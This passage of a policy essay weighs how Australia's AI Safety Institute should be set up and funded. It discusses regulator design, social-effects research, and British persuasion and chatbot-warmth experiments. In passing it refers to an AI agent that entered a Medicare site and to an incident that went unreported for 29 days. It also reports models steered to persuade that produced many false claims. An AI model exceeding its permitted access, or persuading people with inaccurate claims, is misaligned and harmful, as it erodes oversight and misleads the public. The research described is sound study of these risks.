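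Separating testing from regulation only partly protects scientific independence. A regulator that has accused a company of wrongdoing has a reason to look for results that support its case. It may also avoid running a test that could oblige it to confront a powerful developer. But an institute without regulatory powers depends on the developer's goodwill, which puts a different kind of pressure on its testers.

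Critics of purely advisory bodies argue that advice works when it is easy to follow. Fixing two security flaws took OpenAI little effort and spared it embarrassment. A developer that delayed a major model by three months could lose its lead over its rivals, and there seems to be no public case of a company delaying a model because a government institute asked. A company may refuse because it believes its model is safe enough, or because it has more to lose from waiting than from the harm, which mostly falls on other people, and in either case the institute can only repeat its advice.

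This is a strong argument for having a regulator, but a much weaker one for putting the testers inside it. Most of the benefits of separation remain if another body has the power to stop a release, so they do not justify Britain's present arrangement, in which no body has that power. On paper, Australia's proposal looks better than the British or European arrangement, provided that the institute's findings reach the regulator.

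The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone or order changes. When it makes a formal safety recommendation, however, the recipient must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it accepts the recommendation and, if not, why. The law also limits the use of the bureau's evidence in court so that people can speak to investigators more freely. A similar duty to reply would suit an AI institute. It would create a record of what the institute advised and who rejected it, and would need hardly any extra staff. The deadline would have to be much shorter, because 90 days after a finding the model might already have millions of users and its developer might have released a newer one.

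A developer with a duty to reply could still refuse to act. The regulator would then have to decide, usually on incomplete evidence, whether to stop a product that many people want. That decision would be easier if the government had already set a threshold, such as a ban on releasing any model whose safeguards let an ordinary user get working help with a biological weapon. The institute could then report whether a model crossed the threshold without also having to argue about where it should be.

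Small countries have less power to enforce any of this. If Australia banned a model, Australians would lose access to it, but the developer could go on training it in the United States. The agent that entered the Medicare site was not an Australian product. The regulator could still punish a company that sells in Australia for hiding an incident, and that threat might have shortened the 29 days. Enforcement would also create more work for the institute, because a regulator will want its technical advisers to check companies' replies, explain results to lawyers and give evidence in appeals. With perhaps ten testers, the institute could easily spend more time on one disputed model than on all the others it was meant to test.

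## Whether to cover social and economic effects

Lost jobs, wider inequality and harm to people's wellbeing depend on who uses a model and what they do with it, so testers can't find them by examining the model alone. The remit of Australia's AI Safety Institute nonetheless includes watching for these effects. It is hard to decide how much of a budget for about twenty people should go to this work, and whether another body would do it better.

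### How researchers measure these effects

A sandbox test can show that a model writes good advertising copy, but not how many copywriters will lose their jobs. That also depends on whether their employers buy the model, whether clients order more copy when it is cheaper, and what other work the copywriters can find.

Economists usually estimate job losses from payroll, tax or survey records. They sort occupations by how much of the work a model could do, then compare employment in the more and less exposed groups before and after AI became common. Suppose the number of copywriters fell by 8% over two years, while the number of similar office workers whose jobs AI hardly affects fell by 3%. The estimated effect of AI is the difference, 5 percentage points. That estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, so an unrelated slump in advertising would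 make it wrong.

Australia's employment department published an analysis of AI and the labour market in July 2026. Albanese, in *AI in Australia's interests*, called it the first research of its kind by any government, and reported that graduate employment was high and software and technology jobs were growing. Those facts are reassuring, but neither measures AI's effect, since software jobs might have grown faster without AI.

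Surveys can cover things that no official record contains, such as whether people turn to a chatbot for comfort. They are fairly cheap, but the people of most interest are often a small part of the sample. In one British survey of 2,028 adults, 4% used AI every day for companionship or emotional support, which is about 80 people. If a third of them reported harm, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. An Australian survey of the same size would be similarly imprecise about any small community.

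Survey figures also depend on definitions. The same British survey found that 33% of adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, reported a similar figure, 31%, for personal and emotional support, but the similarity is misleading because theirs is a share of regular AI users, not of all adults.

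Usage data would answer many of these questions better, because it records what people did instead of what they remember doing, but the companies hold it. The UK AI Security Institute has found some ways around this. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it analysed public posts in an online community of more than two million people that discusses AI companions. During one service outage, users posted over 30 times as often as normal, and many described anxiety or poor sleep. Upset people are the most likely to post, so this shows that some users are strongly attached to their chatbots but not how many.

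In a field trial, an employer might give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff and compare the two groups' output, hours and job satisfaction some months later. Random selection rules out the possibility that the staff with the tool did better because they were keener to begin with. But a trial in one firm is poor evidence of what happens to wages once every competitor has the same tool.

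Some effects are partly testable on the model itself.

| Effect | What testers can learn from the model | What they need people or records for |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Which tasks it can do | Employment and pay over several years |
| Inequality | Very little | Who uses AI and how their incomes change |
| Wellbeing | Whether it flatters users or encourages attachment | Trials lasting weeks, health surveys |
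| Persuasion | How many claims it makes and how many are true | Opinions before and after a conversation |
| Advice to vulnerable users | Whether its answers to invented cases are safe | Whether people follow the advice |
| Local languages | How good and how safe its answers are | Who depends on it in that language |

To test a model's advice, for example, testers can write a hundred messages from an invented teenager with an eating disorder and ask specialists to mark the replies. They would learn what the model tells such a person, but not what the person does next. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on the effects of personalised models, describes an earlier experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another, people rarely adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. The worst advice may therefore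 not do the most damage, and a tester who marked only the content of the replies would miss this.

### The British persuasion experiments

Britain's AI Security Institute has studied people as well as models in its work on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments by researchers from the institute and several universities. The institute announced the study's publication in *Science*.

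Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in Britain took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. They rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then gave a second rating. The researchers told the model to argue for a position on one issue from a politically balanced set of 707. They measured the persuasive effect by comparing the group's average opinion afterwards with that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

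Averaged across conditions, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The experiments mainly tested what makes a model persuasive. Size helped a little, with ten times as much training computation adding about 1.6 points. How the developer trained the model afterwards could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point, which is surprising given the worry about AI tailoring propaganda to each voter. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model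 told only to be as persuasive as it could.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised the effect of a small version of Llama, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This result has the clearest bearing on security because it means that safeguards on the big commercial models would not stop a determined propagandist.

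The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models, using an AI marker whose ratings they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to produce more false ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to rely on information and 78% of the time otherwise. When the researchers told one model to invent its facts, it became no more persuasive, so the falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason the models persuaded people. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with nearly 30% of the claims inaccurate.

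These effects are large, but they were measured in people who had agreed to pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues thought the most important limit might be that few people will choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot outside a survey. All the participants lived in Britain, and the study measured opinions, not votes. The UK AI Security Institute also slightly overstated the evidence in its summary, writing that persuasiveness increased with model size among both open models and the companies' closed ones. In the paper, the trend among models that developers had trained in their own ways was too weak to distinguish from zero.

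A follow-up paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and added human opponents. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than every group of people tested. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. A further eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait about 90 seconds before each reply.

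The last of the four experiments went beyond opinions and tested whether AI could persuade people to give real money to Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers, but the canvassers had to work by text, and some of their skill probably lies in talking to people directly.

Ordinary chatbot use looks less alarming than deliberate persuasion. The British institute found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before Britain's 2024 general election. In its experiments, people who asked a chatbot about political issues ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. Those chatbots were answering questions, whereas the ones in the persuasion studies were instructed to change people's minds. A government that ran only the persuasion studies would learn what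 a campaign could do with AI, but could easily overestimate AI's current effect on voters.

### A month of talking to a chatbot

Emotional reliance develops over weeks, so a single conversation is a poor way to study it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Five of the seven authors worked at the British institute, and two of those five also worked at the University of Oxford.

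The researchers changed the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder in small steps. The warmest version joked, described feelings and sought a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided forming one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions, and to either emotional or political topics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

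The warmer models were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment, measured by people's sadness when conversations ended, was about 6 points higher with the warmer models, and this gap tended to grow over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. After four weeks, the warm models had produced no detectable benefit or harm to mental health or social life.

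Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, and the researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were close to that level. This should interest developers because they often train models on people's reactions to short conversations, when warmth is most appealing. But the "dependency" pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis, and four weeks is a short time to study a habit that may last years. The trial also studied the general population, so it could easily have missed severe harm to a few vulnerable people.

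### What Britain chose to study

The UK AI Security Institute now has a permanent Societal Resilience Team that does some of this research. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's priorities as overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. The team selects risks that current or near-term frontier models make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it thinks it can track and reduce. Its methods include collecting online data and running experiments with users, and it pays outside researchers through its Challenge Fund grants.

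The work on finance shows how much a team can learn from public information. The institute searched almost 28,000 listings of tools that let AI agents use outside services, and classified more than 1,000 finance tools by how much each lets an agent do alone. From December 2024 to July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of just reading data. A listing doesn't prove that anyone uses the tool, but a central bank would want to know about the trend.

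Labour markets are on the team's longer list of interests but not among its four priorities. The institute has said that it looks for social effects "closely coupled with capability progress" rather than more diffuse economic or environmental ones. Even with nearly US$90 million a year, the British institute mostly limits itself to effects that it can study better because it knows the models well.

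### The case for widening

Weatherall argues that AI is already harming Australians. Her examples include apps that produce fake nude images, more convincing scams, cloned voices, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers and encouraged them to hurt themselves. She also cites a United Nations scientific panel that raised concerns about inequality and the concentration of power. Biological weapons are still an important risk, but a government that studies only possible catastrophes will be badly informed about harms its citizens already experience.

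Kate Conroy, the institute's general manager, seems to agree. Weatherall reports that she told the AI Safety Forum in July about plans to address immediate harms as well as frontier risks, with attention to the most marginalised and vulnerable people. Most of the AI safety professionals surveyed in late 2025 also wanted the institute to cover both immediate harms and frontier risks.

Australia can use British results on hacking and biology. But nobody abroad will measure whether AI is closing off entry-level jobs in Brisbane or giving people in remote communities worse answers about government services, so Australia would have to do that itself. Even the British results on persuasion may not fully apply. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so people with little interest in politics vote too, and they might be easier or harder to persuade than the British participants.

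A small team adds little to capability tests. With perhaps ten testers, Australia's institute will often repeat tests that Britain's technical staff of more than a hundred have already done. Repetition has some value, as the joint exercises showed, but the tenth team to test a well-known model probably discovers less than the first to run a month-long trial with Australian teenagers.

Ministers themselves make the argument from public trust. Charlton said the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI was a shortage of trust, ahead of shortages of talent, capital or energy. Many people worry about their own work. In Dynamic Business, the payroll company ADP reported that 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week, but only 13% expect it to improve their job responsibilities in the coming year. Parliament's AI committee heard that staff often feel management has imposed AI on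 them. An institute with nothing to tell these workers about their jobs would do little for their trust, even if its cyber tests were excellent.

Unions could help researchers reach workers whose employers would rather not take part in a study. The institute's parent department invited unions, industry groups and charities to information sessions in April 2026, and the employment minister is discussing AI at work with unions. Unions and employers both have a stake in the results, so researchers would need to settle the questions and methods before either saw any data.

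Public trust in AI is a risky goal for a research body, though. Research might find that AI is putting people out of work, which would make the public trust AI less. If ministers judge the institute by how confident Australians feel about AI, its staff will have a reason to avoid the subjects most likely to produce bad news.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that the institute has only two or three people for each dangerous subject, which is too few for its present tasks, and the government now wants it to advise a new regulator as well. If it also studied employment, inequality and wellbeing, it might end up with one person for each of seven subjects and produce no work that a minister could rely on.

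Social research also needs different skills, although this matters more for some subjects than others. The institute's job advertisements accepted backgrounds in psychometrics and behavioural science, so it may already employ people who could design a persuasion experiment. A month-long trial is harder because it needs ethics approval and someone to look after participants who become distressed. Labour economics is a different profession, and a specialist in breaking safeguards would be of little help in analysing payroll records.

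Other bodies have better data, too. The Australian Bureau of Statistics can legally require businesses and households to answer its surveys, and the tax office has records of what people earn. An AI institute could only ask people for such information. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' part of the National AI Plan, also leaves existing agencies and regulators responsible for "identifying, assessing, and addressing" AI harms in their own fields. If the institute began its own study of unfair automated decisions, a regulator might fairly ask why it had not been given the money instead.

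Social and economic effects are also politically sensitive, because people disagree strongly about wages, immigration, free speech and what counts as discrimination. British ministers dropped bias and free speech from their institute's focus in 2025, and a finding about AI and unemployment could cause as much trouble in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has said that "we should not treat AI as a threat to good jobs". A team inside the industry department that found AI was such a threat would contradict him without the legal independence that protects a national statistics office.

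But avoiding social research doesn't keep an institute out of politics. *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, a journalist's newsletter about Conroy's appointment, called even the decision about which risks to focus on "fairly consequential". If the institute studied only attacks and runaway systems, many Australians would reasonably conclude that the government cared less about their jobs. The persuasion researchers handled a similar problem by choosing a politically balanced set of issues and registering their experimental plans in advance. That works for a well-defined experiment, but it would be harder to do in a study of whether AI has made Australia less equal, because people would disagree about what to measure even before seeing any results.

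### Where the two horizons leave gaps

Charlton's split between two horizons, with regulators handling near-term harms and the institute handling frontier risks, seems to answer all this. He argued that the two call for "different instincts and institutional capability", and that neither should crowd the other out. The split makes good sense for a faulty medical device or an employer who spies on staff, because a regulator knows the industry, can demand documents and can punish an offender.

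Relying on regulators works less well when nobody has broken a law. A company may be acting legally when it replaces half its office staff with software or sells a chatbot that people find hard to give up. Regulators mostly investigate breaches and rarely study how a lawful product changes its users. Neither of Charlton's lists of examples included job losses or inequality. In his July speech, Albanese assigned AI's role in the workplace to the employment minister and its role in productivity to the treasurer, but gave nobody the job of finding out who gains and who loses.

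Persuasion is also hard to classify. Charlton put the power of chatbots to influence millions of people among the frontier risks, so by his division it belongs to the institute. But studying it properly means recruiting thousands of people and measuring their opinions, which is social research. The horizons separate familiar harms from unfamiliar ones, but for a small institute deciding whom to hire, it is more useful to separate harms that a laboratory can measure from harms that it can't.

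### What A$1.5 million a year would buy

If Australia's institute spent a fifth of its average budget of A$7.5 million on social and economic effects, it would have A$1.5 million for that work. On the staffing assumptions used earlier, 70% of that, or A$1.05 million, would pay for about four researchers at A$250,000 each. The remaining A$450,000 would have to cover participants, data and computing.

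The British studies give some idea of what that money would buy. The persuasion follow-up paid its ordinary persuaders £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 2,028 people to each complete 21 sessions of 15 minutes in a month-long trial would cost about £128,000, or nearly A$250,000. That is more than half of the A$450,000, before any fees to the recruitment website. Repeating all three of the original persuasion experiments, with 76,977 people taking 20 minutes each, would cost roughly A$600,000.

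A smaller persuasion study, with 1,000 people in each of two groups, would cost about A$15,000 in payments. Assuming opinions on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be 1.96 × 30 × √(2/1,000), or about 2.6 points. That is precise enough to confirm a 9-point effect in Australia, but not to show which of two similar models is more persuasive. The institute could therefore check cheaply whether a British finding holds locally, and let Britain do the expensive work of explaining it.

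The rest of the institute would shrink from about 21 people to 17. If two of the four people lost came from its ten or so testers, about eight testers would remain, or two for each of the four main dangers. Four new researchers could do one or two good studies a year, but they could not continuously monitor jobs, wages, wellbeing and public debate across a country.

### Other places to put the work

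Governments have tried several arrangements, most of them too recently for anyone to judge the results with much confidence.

| Option | Example | Result so far | Main difficulty for Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the testing institute | Britain | Large published experiments and a permanent team | About a sixteenth of the British budget |
| Use a separate unit | Australia's employment department | A published labour-market analysis | Covers only one kind of effect |
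| Pay outside researchers | Britain's Challenge Fund | Grants in the team's priority areas | The institute has no grant fund |
| Ask a coordinating office | Australia's Office of AI | Proposals for standards | Measuring effects is not among its stated tasks |

Britain has the best results from widening its institute's remit, partly because the work combined technical and social skills. The researchers had to retrain models to make them more persuasive, or adjust their internal activity to make them friendlier, and then run careful trials with thousands of people. A statistics office would struggle to alter the models, and many psychology departments would struggle with both the models and the trials. The British institute had outside help, and only three of the original persuasion study's ten authors listed it as their sole employer. The papers do not describe any law or product that changed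 because of them, so their success as research is clearer than their effect on policy.

Having a separate unit study social and economic effects avoids taking testers away from their work. The employment department is the obvious choice for studying effects on jobs, since it already has an analysis to build on and regular contact with employers and unions. It may not know what next year's models will be able to do, but the institute could help. One tester might list the common tasks of 50 occupations, check every six months which tasks the latest models can complete, and pass the results to the department's economists. A new unit would be harder to justify, because it would need its own managers, computer systems and ministerial briefings before it had measured anything.

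Outside researchers could do much of the rest. Enock and Margetts ran their survey at a university, and universities already have ethics committees and specialists in subjects such as loneliness and labour law. A professor can also publish a politically awkward result more easily than a public servant can. If the same A$1.5 million paid for one manager at A$250,000, the remaining A$1.25 million would cover five grants of A$250,000 each. The institute would have to set up a grant fund or buy the research under contract. However, academics often publish a year or two after they collect their data, by which time the model they studied may be out of date.

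The Office of AI, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, is well placed to decide which agency measures what, but less suited to doing the measuring itself. The department does not list measurement among the office's tasks. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that the first proposals for the new national standards, in September, covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting. The office's closeness to the prime minister also helps it settle disputes between departments, but makes it awkward for the office to publish bad news about the government's plans for AI.

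For a country with Australia's budget, splitting the work seems better than moving all of it into the institute. Economists elsewhere in government can measure jobs and wages, and universities can run the long trials. The institute could keep perhaps two people to study questions that require control over the model, such as how persuasive a chatbot is with Australian voters or how it responds to a distressed teenager. They could also turn outside research into advice for regulators. This would cost about A$500,000 a year in staff, a third of the sum above, and would probably take one or two people from testing instead of four.

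The split would work better if researchers had more data, and a coordinating office that drafts legislation can help provide it. Neely reports that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. Having a person review the program's output does not exempt them. A small team could use those policies to roughly map where Australian organisations let software make decisions about people, without needing AI companies to cooperate. The legislation planned for 2027 could go further and require the largest developers to give approved researchers anonymised figures on how Australians use their products.
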